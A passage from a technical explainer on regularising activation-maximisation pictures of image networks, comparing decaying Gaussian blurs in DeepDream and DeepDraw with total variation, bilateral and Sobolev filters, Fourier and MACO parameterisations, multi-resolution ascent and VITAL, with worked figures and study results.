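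The tutorial's printed figures show how strong this blur becomes. In an example with a picture of the Hulk, the blurred gradient had a standard deviation of about 1.8 at the first step and 0.08 at the last. Without blur it would have been 3, since the program adds three copies of a gradient already scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The blur therefore left about 60 per cent of the gradient's strength at the start and 2.5 per cent at the end. To compensate, the program multiplied the last gradient by a factor 24 times as large as it used for the first, so the late, very smooth updates changed the picture as much as the early, sharper ones.

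Pedersen also blurs across the three colour values of each pixel. This makes the updates nearly grey, so the picture changes in shape but mostly keeps its original colours. Without this blur, according to the tutorial, pictures tend towards pastel, psychedelic colours. Pedersen also blurs the photograph with σ = 0.5 before shrinking it each time, to prevent artefacts. Google's code shrinks the photograph by linear interpolation alone.

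Other tutorials copied this version. *Deep Dream*, part of a popular series on pythonprogramming.net, reuses Pedersen's code and links to it. Stack Abuse's *DeepDream with Keras and Tensorflow* teaches "the DeepDream algorithm, with gaussian gradient smoothing". HackerNoon's *DeepDream explained (with code in PyTorch)* uses octaves as its main technique and includes Gaussian blurring as an optional way to smooth the image. Aleksa Gordić's *pytorch deepdream* (2020) also smooths the gradient, but its introduction attributes the size of the features to the range of image sizes.

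Some programs with the same name blur the image instead. *Deep Dream using the Inception v5 network* (Mital, 2017) blurs each colour channel with a Gaussian of σ = 1.5 every ten steps, and shrinks all pixel values by 0.2 per cent at every step. It has an optional filter that sets the faintest pixels to zero, and it doesn't use octaves. It shares Google's name and the option of using a whole layer as the target, but is otherwise closer to the method of Yosinski and colleagues. Over the default 100 steps, the ten blurs equal one blur with σ = 4.7, so a photograph would lose much of its fine detail. Google's version restores that detail at every octave.

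The starting image may explain why some people found a blur necessary. *Feature Visualization II*, an online explainer by blbadger, builds its Deep Dream on an earlier method that started from random noise. Gradient steps alone rarely turned the noise into a recognisable image, so the method added Gaussian smoothing, jitter and octaves. Mordvintsev had the same difficulty with channels in 2016 and chose the pyramid.

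The official Keras and TensorFlow tutorials stay closer to the original. Keras' *Deep Dream* uses three octaves, again with a ratio of 1.4, and 20 steps at each. It rescales the gradient and restores the photograph's lost detail after each enlargement. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* is a self-described "minimal implementation" of the method in Google's blog post. Each update divides the gradient by its standard deviation, adds it to the image and clips the result, with no blur.

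## Can a blur that weakens over time give both shape and detail?

If the width of the blur is fixed, a wide blur favours large, coherent shapes but leaves them soft, while a narrow one keeps edges but lets in noise and scattered fragments. A compromise is to start with a wide blur, so that the overall shape settles first, and then narrow it so that the gradient can add detail. Øygard used such a schedule for his class pictures in 2015, and his class-mixing notebook gives the exact widths.

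### Øygard's 500 steps

The notebook runs in four stages:

| Stage | Steps | Canvas width | Blur width σ | σ at the original scale | Step size | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 350 pixels | 2.5 to 0.78 | 2.5 to 0.78 | 6 | final classifier |
| 2 | 150 | 420 pixels | 0.94 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.65 | 6 | final classifier |
| 3 | 150 | 504 pixels | 0.94 to 0.44 | 0.65 to 0.31 | 3 | later auxiliary classifier |
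| 4 | 10 | 504 pixels | 0.44 to 0.304 | 0.31 to 0.21 | 3 | earlier auxiliary classifier |

The auxiliary classifiers are two extra outputs, attached to GoogLeNet's middle layers, that help the network train. Within each stage, σ falls linearly.

Relative to the picture, the blur narrows throughout the run. Its width in pixels rises from 0.78 to 0.94 at the start of stages 2 and 3, but the program has just enlarged the picture by a factor of 1.2, which widens any softness already in it by the same factor. Each of these stages therefore starts with the same blur, relative to the picture, that the previous stage ended with.

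The formula for an ideal Gaussian shows how much contrast stripes keep in a single blur at different points in the schedule:

| Period of the stripes | σ = 2.5 | σ = 0.78 | σ = 0.44 | σ = 0.304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 62% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 8 pixels | 15% | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| 4 pixels | 0.04% | 47% | 79% | 89% |
| 2 pixels | practically 0% | 5% | 38% | 63% |

At first, only patterns wider than about 13 pixels keep more than half their contrast, which rules out fur and whiskers. By the end of the first stage, this limit has fallen to about 4 pixels. The last ten steps hardly blur the image, even less than you would expect from the table, because the notebook's software samples the bell curve at whole pixels. As a result, the finest stripes keep 74 per cent of their contrast at σ = 0.44 and about 97 per cent in the last step.

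Blurring the image acts like a penalty on fine stripes, so the schedule gradually reduces that penalty. For stripes with a period of 8 pixels, the penalty's weight falls to about 1 per cent of its initial value, even though the smaller steps in the last two stages double it.

However, the notebook changes the image size, step size and target as well as the blur, so good pictures from it show that the combination works but not how much the narrowing blur contributes.

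### Does the early blur still matter at the end?

In a simple case, starting with a wide blur does not change the final picture. Suppose, as before, that the activation has a single peak and that plain ascent closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap at each step. With image blurring at σ = 2.5, stripes with a period of 8 pixels settle at 1.7 per cent of their ideal strength. At σ = 0.78 they settle at 33 per cent, and at σ = 0.304 at 78 per cent. A run that keeps σ at 0.304 from the beginning also ends at 78 per cent, because the picture adjusts to the current blur within a few dozen steps.

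The case for weakening the blur over time therefore depends on the activation having many local peaks, as it does in real networks. The wide blur makes the ascent begin with a large shape. When the blur narrows, that shape already excites the unit, so the gradient may refine it instead of starting new fragments elsewhere.

Later blurring can still erase the early shape, though. For a single class, the blurs in stages 2 to 4 are together equivalent to one blur with σ of roughly 11 pixels at the original scale. Without gradient updates, stripes with a period of 32 pixels would lose almost nine tenths of their contrast. The updates have to keep restoring the shape, which they do only if it still raises the activation.

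When the image itself is blurred, the order of the widths matters a great deal, because running Øygard's schedule backwards would finish with the widest blur and remove the detail. The order wouldn't matter if the blur were applied to a constant gradient instead, since each blur would affect only the new update.

### What Øygard changed in DeepDream

The notebook keeps much of the structure of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. It still divides by the gradient's mean size, clips pixel values and works at increasing image sizes. Øygard replaced the whole-layer target with a single class score. He also removed the random shift from the ascent step and added a Gaussian blur of the image at the end of the step.

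The notebook still uses a form of jitter, so the blur adds to jitter more than it replaces it. GoogLeNet takes an input of only 224 × 224 pixels, so before each step the program crops a square of that size from the larger canvas at a slightly random position. The position varies with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in the first stage, about 13 in the second and about 30 in the last two. As in DeepDream, this prevents the checkerboard patterns from always landing on the same pixels.

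Øygard probably made his original class pictures by blurring the image, as this notebook does, although *Feature Visualization* credits him with blurring the gradient. In *Peeking inside Convnets* he blurred the image and called his method "pretty much the same technique" as the one behind the class pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski still cite the class pictures as the source of their own decaying gradient blur.

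Øygard released the code as DeepDraw, along with an album of pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The code built partly on Kyle McDonald's modifications. Writing as auduno in *DeepDraw*, Øygard noted that the settings suited GoogLeNet but that users could easily adapt the code to other networks. *Action Deep Draw* later adapted it to networks that recognise actions in video.

The class-mixing version draws two classes close together by alternating steps between them, for 1,000 steps in total. For a gibbon in a poncho, the two centres are 50 pixels apart. *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), Øygard's post about these experiments, shows foxes beneath an erupting volcano and a gorilla that seems to be playing a French horn. He said these were the best of a number of attempts. Mixtures of two animals, such as a bee and a gibbon, mostly failed.

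### Clear pictures from a shallow network, confused ones from deeper networks

When Øygard applied the narrowing blur to hidden units, the results depended on the network. VGG-S has only five convolutional layers, and many of the pictures from the last layer were easy to recognise, including pitched roofs, ship masts, bottle tops and the head of a bird. He made each picture by maximising the activation at a single position in a channel's map.

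Øygard also had to modify the network slightly. ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is negative, so a blank starting image often left the ascent with no gradient to follow. He replaced it with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of a negative value through. This had little effect on the network's predictions, so he assumed it didn't much affect the pictures either.

The same technique worked less well in deeper networks. Pictures of units in GoogLeNet's layer 4c were more detailed than those from VGG-S, but they looked unreal, and some resembled the "puppyslugs" from DeepDream. The centre of each picture generally seemed to represent the unit well, while the edges filled with random details. In VGG-16, Øygard could make out some kind of dog, a theatre and a brass instrument with blob-like players, but most of the pictures were much harder to interpret.

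He suggested that deeper networks add more "structural noise". To recognise a dog in any pose, a network discards some information about pose, lighting and position at each layer. Gradient ascent has to restore this information, and the details restored at one layer may not fit those restored at another. The details restored at one layer might include a snout pointing left, while those at another include an ear that belongs to a head facing right. With more layers, such mismatches could overwhelm the object. A blur can't correct them, because a misplaced ear may be as large as a correctly placed one.

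Øygard presented this as a hypothesis and didn't test it. His class pictures are some evidence against it, because they were recognisable even though GoogLeNet's final classifier is deeper than layer 4c. But they used a more elaborate schedule, and a class may be a clearer subject than whatever a hidden unit detects. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, so a confusing picture can also come from a unit that responds to several things.

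A result from Szokalski and Modrzejewski is consistent with Øygard's hypothesis. They got clear pictures from early layers of an image generator before adding most of their regularisers, and attributed this to the short path back from those layers to the input. But early layers also detect simpler patterns, so the shorter path may not be the only reason.

### Sharpening a blurry object

For *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues combined jitter with a Gaussian blur whose radius gradually decreased, and compared the pictures with those from jitter and a total variation penalty, the main alternative at the time. They judged the two methods equally good. They had found that a constant small blur left pictures too soft, so reducing the blur over time seems to have removed its main drawback.

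They gave three reasons for the result. The smoothing helps the ascent find local optima with more overall structure, the shrinking radius leaves less blur in the final picture, and jitter makes the picture sharper. They didn't test these reasons separately. In the total variation runs, jitter made no visible difference, so its contribution here is uncertain.

Pictures made with the shrinking blur still had unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several lighthouses for the "beacon" class. A wide blur at the start can't stop the ascent from adding new fragments once the blur has narrowed.

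Centre-biased regularisation, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in the same paper, is meant to prevent this. It also starts with a blurry object and sharpens it later, but it smooths the image by reducing total variation. After each gradient step, the program looks for an image with less total variation that is still close to the current one. A setting λ controls how close it must stay, so a larger λ gives a sharper picture.

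The first three phases have 150 steps each. λ rises from 0.001 to 0.08 and then to 2, while the step size falls from 11 to 6 and then to 1. The smaller steps are meant to preserve the object from the first phase and make new copies less likely. The canvas grows by 20 per cent between phases, from 227 to 272 and then 327 pixels across. The program takes its 227-pixel crops only from near the middle, so the outer parts of the canvas receive fewer updates.

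Two short final phases use only the central 127 × 127 pixels of each gradient. The first sharpens the middle of the canvas in 30 steps. The second sharpens the rest in ten steps at random positions, so that the edges don't look too soft by comparison.

For the "milk can" class, this produced one can in the middle of the picture. Across the examples, repeated fragments were much rarer than with earlier methods, although the technique doesn't guarantee a single object. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gradual sharpening, since the restriction to the centre and the falling step size also discourage new fragments.

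Nguyen and colleagues also started some runs from the average of 15 similar photographs, which is a blurry picture with a rough layout. Adding centre-biased regularisation to these runs did not substantially improve the results, perhaps because the average already supplied the layout. This suggests that a wide early blur matters less when the starting image already has an overall shape.

### Falling in a straight line, or stopping abruptly

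Stergiou (2021), in *The Mind's Eye*, reduced the width of a Gaussian blur linearly over the whole run. Apart from a negligible correction, the width at step t of T is

σ(t) = σ_start + (σ_end − σ_start) · t / T

The learning rate, a denoising filter and a mask that concentrates the gradient on the centre follow the same linear schedule. The user chooses the starting and final values. Stergiou wanted to show a layer's most active features together, so the objective pushes the image towards the layer's typical response to a group of similar photographs.

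The pictures from later layers for the "screw" class show metallic surfaces, threads and different types of screw head. But each run starts from a weighted average of ten photographs, and there is no comparison with a constant blur. The overall shapes may therefore come more from the photographs than from the weakening blur.

blbadger's *Image Generation with Classification Models I* uses an even simpler schedule on InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet. The program blurs the image with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter in each of the first 75 steps and not at all in the last 25. The idea is again to form the general shape before filling in the details. Compared with no blurring, the pictures became more recognisable, and different starting images for "tractor" brought out the tyre tread, the wheel or the smokestack. Small bright spikes remained, which made the pictures look dim until blbadger adjusted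 the brightness and contrast.

Stopping the blur abruptly gives noise more time to return. Under a constant gradient, 25 unblurred steps would build the finest stripes up to about half the strength of stripes with a period of 16 pixels. Øygard's schedule has only ten steps with almost no blur, and the blur is already narrow before they begin.

### A test on an image generator

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) examined whether a decaying blur suits some targets better than others. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on images in many artistic styles, and visualised one layer that earlier research had linked to objects.

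The targets were the layer's raw channels and the features of a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the layer's activations using a few active features at a time. This makes each feature more likely to represent one recognisable thing.

A feature can play different roles early and late in denoising, so the researchers picked up to three points at which each target was most active and made a separate picture for each point. They optimised the model's compressed version of the image with Adam for 100 steps. Each cell of this compressed grid covers 8 × 8 pixels, so a blur of σ = 0.5 cells corresponds to about 4 pixels in the finished picture.

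For the decaying gradient blur, they tried σ settings of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on six raw channels and six autoencoder features:

| Target | Effect of the blur | Chosen σ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw channels | 0.5 usually gave clearer shapes and more contrast; higher settings blurred too much | 0.5 |
| Autoencoder features | four of six looked best without blur; the other two showed no clear difference | 0 |

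A total variation penalty gave a similar pattern, with a weight of 0.5 for the raw channels and 0 for the autoencoder features. The features therefore seem sensitive to smoothing in general, not just to a Gaussian blur. In one raw channel, however, any total variation penalty removed the feather-like texture, while a mild gradient blur made the shapes more defined. This fits how the two methods work, since the penalty discourages detail in the image, while blurring the gradient slows the rate at which detail appears.

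The final pictures also differed between raw channels and autoencoder features. One raw channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and another gave butterfly shapes at one point in the series but noise at others. Autoencoder features showed roses, cables and human figures. One of these features produced diagonal strokes, and the images that activated it most shared little apart from a diagonal composition.

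The evidence for the two blur settings is thin. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned on only the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 autoencoder features. For the blur test, they chose six of each whose starting pictures looked most promising. They compared the results by eye, since there is no accepted measure of how easy such pictures are to interpret. They also tuned one group of settings at a time, so a different order might have led to different choices.

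The program also suppressed fine detail by dividing each frequency component of the gradient by its frequency, so the test measured the blur's additional effect. The results might be different if the blur alone controlled the noise.

The study also gives little evidence on whether a wide early blur helps to form the overall shape. Each run began with a picture that the model had generated while the researchers boosted the target feature, so a rough shape was often already there. When they began from random noise instead, every target they tested ended in noise. They varied the strength of the decaying blur but never compared it with a constant one.

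Longer runs didn't help. On the two raw channels and two autoencoder features tested, 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the higher learning rates brought back visible fine noise, even with frequency scaling switched on. Filtering the gradient delays this noise but doesn't prevent it, so this kind of schedule also depends on stopping before the noise appears.

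## Which methods suppress noise but keep edges, and when is blur still chosen?

A Gaussian blur softens edges along with noise because its weights depend only on the distance between pixels, not their colours. Some alternatives take colour into account. Others change which parameters gradient ascent adjusts, so that noise builds up more slowly or not at all. Most need more computation or have extra settings to tune, which helps explain why some researchers still use a blur.

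### Total variation and the cost of an edge

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the brightness along a row rises by h over w pixels in equal steps. Each of the w differences is then h/w, and two possible penalties on roughness come to

total variation = w · (h/w) = h

squared differences = w · (h/w)² = h²/w

The squared penalty falls as the edge gets wider, so it rewards blurring. Total variation is the same at any width. The next table compares them for a rise of 100 brightness levels, and for a row of faint static that alternates between two values 10 levels apart:

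| Pattern along a row | Total variation | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 pixel wide | 100 | 10,000 |
| Edge 5 pixels wide | 100 | 2,000 |
| Edge 20 pixels wide | 100 | 500 |
| Static, 20 differences of 10 levels | 200 | 2,000 |

Total variation penalises the static twice as heavily as the sharp edge, while the squared penalty is five times as heavy for the edge as for the static.

Minimising total variation still weakens small details more than large shapes. A bright square with sides of s pixels has an outline of 4s pixels, so dimming it by one level reduces the total variation by 4s and changes s² pixels. If a program minimises half the sum of squared pixel changes plus μ times the image's total variation, the square loses 4μ/s levels of contrast. With μ = 2, a square 20 pixels wide loses 0.4 levels, and a single bright pixel loses 8. Faint texture can therefore disappear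 while large shapes keep their sharp outlines.

Total variation is also harder to minimise than a blur is to apply. The penalty pulls two neighbouring pixels together equally hard whether they differ by 100 levels or by 0.1. If they differ by 0.1 and each moves 0.5 towards the other, they overshoot and end up 0.9 apart in the opposite direction. The next step moves them back, so flat areas never quite settle. Baust and colleagues note that minimising total variation requires either a small constant, which removes the abrupt change in the pull at zero difference, or a more elaborate algorithm.

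Nguyen and colleagues chose a more elaborate algorithm for their 2016 work. Their smoothing step minimises

TV(z) + (λ/2)‖z − x‖²

where x is the current image, z is the smoothed one, TV is the total variation and λ controls how close z stays to x. After each step of ascent, the program runs 100 iterations of split Bregman, a method suited to penalties of this kind. Their centre-biased schedule has 490 steps of ascent and therefore 49,000 smoothing iterations, although none of these requires a pass through the network. They found this more flexible than including the penalty in the objective, and the results slightly better. Fairly good pictures emerged even with total variation as the only regulariser.

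*Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) combines total variation, which smooths an image while keeping edges, with random transformations to visualise networks that outline tumours in brain scans. The researchers shifted and slightly rotated the image at each step and found that this greatly reduced high-frequency noise, so total variation was not solely responsible for the cleaner pictures.

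*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) still uses this combination to visualise features that a sparse autoencoder found in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The objective subtracts penalties on total variation and squared pixel values, and each step randomly pads, shifts, scales and rotates the image. The method uses no Gaussian blur. For a "golf ball" feature, circular shapes emerged from the noise first, followed by the ball's dimpled texture.

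Flovik also defined total variation slightly differently, taking the square root of the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical differences at each pixel instead of adding their absolute values. Adding absolute values penalises a diagonal edge about 1.4 times as much as a vertical edge of the same length, and the square root largely removes this bias.

### The bilateral filter

Tyka took a different approach in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*. A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels as a Gaussian blur does, but gives less weight to those with a different colour. For a neighbour at distance d whose colour differs by c, the weight is proportional to

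exp(−d² / 2σ²) · exp(−c² / 2ρ²)

The first factor is the ordinary Gaussian. The second depends on ρ, which sets how different two colours can be before the filter stops mixing them.

Suppose ρ is 20 brightness levels. A neighbouring pixel that differs by 10 levels because of noise keeps 88 per cent of its Gaussian weight, so the filter smooths out faint noise. A pixel across an edge of 150 levels keeps less than a trillionth, so the two sides hardly mix. But across an edge of only 20 levels, a pixel keeps 61 per cent, and the filter softens the edge almost as a Gaussian would.

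The filter can also preserve noise. If a single pixel differs from all its neighbours by 150 levels, the filter gives those neighbours almost no weight and leaves the pixel almost unchanged. In activation maximisation, the filter must therefore remove noise while it is still faint, before repeated updates make it look like an edge.

Tyka's post shows GoogLeNet pictures of seven classes, including a tarantula, a pelican and an artichoke, but doesn't compare them with Gaussian versions. *Feature Visualization* describes the bilateral filter as only a slight improvement on blurring. The filter also adds a setting, ρ, that has to suit the picture's contrast, whereas a Gaussian blur has only its width.

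### Sobolev gradients

Baust and colleagues wanted a filter that was as easy to apply as a Gaussian but smoothed less. Their starting point was the idea behind preconditioning, that the steepest direction depends on how one measures the size of a change to the image. They measured the size of a change v by

‖v‖² + γ‖∇v‖²

where ∇v contains the differences between neighbouring pixels and γ sets how much they count. Mathematicians call this a Sobolev norm. The steepest direction under this measure is the original gradient, with stripes of frequency ω multiplied by

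S(ω) = 1 / (1 + γω²)

This falls much more slowly at high frequencies than the Gaussian does. With γ = 0.5, it matches a Gaussian of σ = 1 on broad stripes:

| Period of the stripes | Contrast left by Gaussian, σ = 1 | Contrast left by Sobolev filter, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 93% | 93% |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 45% |
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | 17% |

The Sobolev filter still treats edges and noise alike, and lets through more of both. It doesn't share total variation's tolerance of sharp edges. Applying it to the image after each step is equivalent to using the squared-difference penalty, which is lower for wider edges.

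In the king crab pictures from VGG19, Baust and colleagues found that the Sobolev filter gave crisper detail than the Gaussian, whether they filtered the image, the gradient or both. But the comparison probably favoured the Sobolev filter, because they chose the two widths so that each filter just filled its grid of weights. A Sobolev filter has longer tails, so it fills the same grid with only about half the Gaussian's variance. Some of the extra sharpness may therefore come from weaker smoothing.

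In their test with reconstructed photographs, total variation scored 44.0 per cent for VGG19 and 5.9 per cent for DenseNet121, in each case only slightly more than Sobolev filtering of the gradient. A Sobolev filter can therefore do about as well as total variation on this task without a special algorithm, but the test didn't compare it with a Gaussian.

### Optimising stripes instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* represents an image as a set of scaled stripe strengths, which suits sharp edges. An edge contains stripes of every frequency, with strengths inversely proportional to frequency, and the scaling follows the same rule. When the stored numbers are all about the same size, the image is a sharp edge if the stripes line up and texture or noise if they don't.

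The method handles colour in a similar way. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, so most of the variation is in brightness. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and stored each colour as three uncorrelated numbers. If C is the covariance matrix of the colour values, a matrix L with C = LLᵀ converts the uncorrelated numbers to red, green and blue. A step of plain gradient ascent then changes the colours by ηCg instead of ηg.

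In an example with only red and green, each channel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A gradient that raises both equally, g = (1, 1), becomes Cg = (1.9, 1.9), while one that raises red and lowers green, g = (1, −1), becomes Cg = (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as the contrast between red and green, which discourages garish colour noise.

Most of the article's pictures come from 2,560 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam's rescaling evens out some of these differences in speed. Each step also transforms the image before it enters the network:

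1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at its borders.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels, then crop off the padding.

A shift moves every pixel by the same amount, while scaling and rotation move each pixel in proportion to its distance from the centre. A pixel 100 pixels from the centre moves about 9 pixels in a 5-degree rotation and 5 pixels in a 5 per cent scaling. Like DeepDream's jitter, these transformations make it harder for fine patterns tied to the network's windows to build up on the same pixels.

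Olah and colleagues found that the new coordinates made the pictures look much better and develop faster, and that the transformations improved them further. They warned that a fully fair comparison was difficult because each method needs its own settings.

### MACO

The Fourier method works less well on some newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten pictures for each ImageNet class of a vision transformer. The pictures contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, an excess they didn't see in older networks such as VGG. They argued that slowing the build-up of fine stripes isn't enough in very deep models, because the noise eventually gets through.

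Their method, called MACO for "magnitude constrained optimization", fixes the strength of every stripe pattern and changes only its position. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The strengths r are averages over ImageNet photographs and never change. The phases φ say where the light and dark parts of each stripe fall, and gradient ascent adjusts only these.

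Changing φ in a single pattern r cos(ωu + φ), where u is the position along a row, slides the stripes sideways but can't make them stronger. The ascent can line up many patterns to form an edge, but it can't give the picture more fine detail than an average photograph has.

MACO can't use less fine detail than average, either. A photograph of a gull against a clear sky has little fine detail outside the bird, but a MACO picture of a gull must contain the average amount, so any detail not used in the gull has to go into the background. Fel and colleagues offer a transparency mask that can hide such areas. It averages the pixel gradients over the run and fades out the parts of the picture that mattered least.

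They compared MACO with the Fourier method and with optimisation in pixel space, using 500 class pictures for each of three networks. The first score in the table measures how far a picture is from real images of its class inside the network. The second, the Fréchet inception distance or FID, compares the overall distribution of features in the pictures with that in photographs. Lower is better for both. The last score is the average accuracy with which six other classifiers recognised the pictures:

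| Score | Network | MACO | Fourier | Pixel space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class images | FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| Distance from class images | ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| Distance from class images | ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| FID | ViT | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| FID | ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 346 |
| Recognised by other networks | FlexiViT | 81% | 40% | not given |
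| Recognised by other networks | ViT | 64% | 40% | not given |
| Recognised by other networks | ResNetV2 | 91% | 38% | not given |

MACO did best on every score, although its lead on FID was small. The pixel-space results are weak evidence about blurring, because the MACO paper mentions only pixel optimisation with ten random transformations. It does cite *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which introduced image blurring, for that method.

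An experiment on FlexiViT suggests that the fixed strengths aren't the main reason for MACO's lead. MACO also crops the image to about a quarter of its size at each step and adds random noise. With the mask, crops and noise removed, MACO's FID rose from 211 to 325, slightly worse than the 313 for the Fourier method without its transformations. Its distance from class images was still slightly better, at 707 against 736. The crops and noise therefore contribute a great deal, and they seem to help MACO more than the transformations help the Fourier method.

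MACO's pictures were also more useful to people. Fel and colleagues showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asked which would activate a unit more. Those who had seen MACO pictures of the unit chose correctly more often than those who had seen Fourier pictures. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than a group that had seen no pictures of the unit.

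### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, built the image from components of different sizes, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels. Their method enlarges all the components to full size, adds them together, and applies a function that keeps the pixel values in range. All the components change at every step, whereas DeepDream processes its octaves one after another.

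This favours broad shapes. In the 28 × 28 component, for example, each number controls a block of roughly 8 × 8 pixels. If the gradient is 1 at all 64 pixels, the contributions add up to a gradient of 64 for that number. One step then moves the whole block by 64η, compared with η from the full-size component. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the contributions cancel and only the finest components respond. In effect, the image moves along the sum of many blurred copies of the gradient and one unblurred copy. The method is therefore related to gradient blurring, but it always keeps some of the finest detail.

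Fort and Whitaker used the method to make pictures from text with CLIP, a network that learned to give matching images and captions similar internal codes. They ran 100 steps, each using 32 randomly shifted copies of the image with added noise. The resulting picture had a spectrum similar to that of a photograph. Optimising the pixels directly gave an adversarial pattern, and adding the random shifts and noise and several CLIP models gave some structure. The picture looked coherent only when they also used multiple resolutions. The random shifts and noise were also necessary, because multiple resolutions alone were not enough.

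The method may not work equally well on every network. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason. They also had to discourage words from appearing in the picture, because CLIP responds to an object's written name as well as to the object itself.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same approach for interpretability, adding components from 8 × 8 pixels upwards to a base image and shifting the result at random. The aim is to avoid patterns that depend on one model's quirks and have little effect on other models.

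### Using real photographs as a guide

Learned generators produce the most realistic pictures. A generator is a second network that turns a list of numbers into a natural-looking image, and the ascent adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. This removes noise and gives sharp edges, but the generator may add details that the network under study doesn't respond to. For example, a generator that has learned that cats have whiskers may include them in pictures of a cat unit even if they don't affect the unit. Fel and colleagues avoided generators because they consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

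*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used photographs without a generator. Its method searches for an image that activates the network's channels in the same way as a set of real images, usually 50, rather than one that maximises an activation. For a class, the real images are random training images of that class, and for a hidden unit they are the image patches that activate it most.

The program compares activations after sorting them. Suppose a channel has values of 3, 9 and 1 at three positions in the new image, and the sorted averages for the photographs are 0, 2 and 5. The largest value, 9, gets the target 5, the middle value, 3, gets 2, and the smallest, 1, gets 0. The gradient then pushes each value towards its target. A channel that responds strongly in only a few places in each photograph should therefore do the same in the new image, which discourages repeated copies of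 a dog's eye.

However, sorting the responses also discards their positions. The targets specify how many strong responses a channel should have but not where, so parts can end up in the wrong place. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in pictures of a Persian cat and a husky, and difficulty with complex objects such as an ambulance.

For hidden units, the method also estimates how much each activation contributes to the unit. Otherwise, a unit for animal faces might produce a picture with grass in it because animals often stand on grass.

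The next table shows results for ResNet50. The first two columns give the share of class pictures that ResNet50 and CLIP recognised. The others come from a study in which 42 people predicted how covering parts of an image would affect a unit:

| Method | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP | People correct, class units | People correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 100% | 95% |
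| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 93% | 89% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 90% | 87% |

Like VITAL, the earlier method DeepInversion matches feature statistics, but it produces pictures only for classes. VITAL came close to the practical limit, since CLIP recognised 69.1 per cent of real photographs.

The differences between methods were much smaller for people than for CLIP. The study covered only four class units and nine hidden units, so it is weak evidence for the size of VITAL's advantage.

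In a separate study of how understandable the pictures were, 58 participants rated how well pictures matched a class name or a set of photographs, and described other pictures in their own words without being told the class. VITAL did best on all three tasks, and descriptions of its pictures were clearly closer in meaning to the correct class name than descriptions of the other methods' pictures.

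MACO did much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where other networks recognised between 64 and 91 per cent of its pictures on average. The networks and image sizes were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much such scores depend on the set-up. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures easier to read when they increased the size from 224 to 1,024 pixels, yet ResNet50's accuracy on them fell from 29.4 to 2.1 per cent.

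VITAL's pictures depend on the chosen photographs, which raises a milder version of the doubt about generators. Adding 20 images from other classes to the reference set reduced CLIP's accuracy from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent. The photographs also influence the picture through every channel that the method matches, including some that may matter little to the unit. Estimating each activation's contribution reduces this problem but relies on another approximate method.

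Even VITAL uses some conventional smoothing. For hidden units, it adds very small penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values, and it shifts the image at every step. Görgün and colleagues found the method worked reasonably well without the penalties, which mainly removed remaining noise and small artefacts.

### When is a blur still useful?

A blur is easy to add and, as Baust and colleagues point out, numerically stable. It needs no reference photographs, second network or special algorithm. These advantages matter most for a quick look at an unfamiliar network, when nobody has yet found suitable settings for a more elaborate method.

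In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, the preferred regulariser was a blur combined with random scaling and shifts. The networks controlled simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, and took a 64 × 64 pixel colour image of the scene as input. At each step, the program scales, shifts and blurs the image, then adds the gradient and clips the result.

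The settings help explain why a blur was so useful. The image starts as random noise with a standard deviation of about 74 brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. The program rescales each gradient to a total length of 0.1, on a scale where white is 1. Because that length is spread over the image's 12,288 values, each step changes a typical value by only 0.23 levels, and all 20 steps together change it by at most about 5 levels.

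Without smoothing, the starting noise would therefore overwhelm the gradient's changes to the image. Twenty blurs with σ = 1 would reduce the noise to about 5 levels, similar to the largest change the gradient could make. In this experiment, the blur had to remove the starting noise as well as suppress noise from the gradient. A longer run, or one that started from plain grey, might have needed the blur less.

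Because the program adds the gradient after blurring, the last update stays unsmoothed, which may explain some of the fine patterns that remained.

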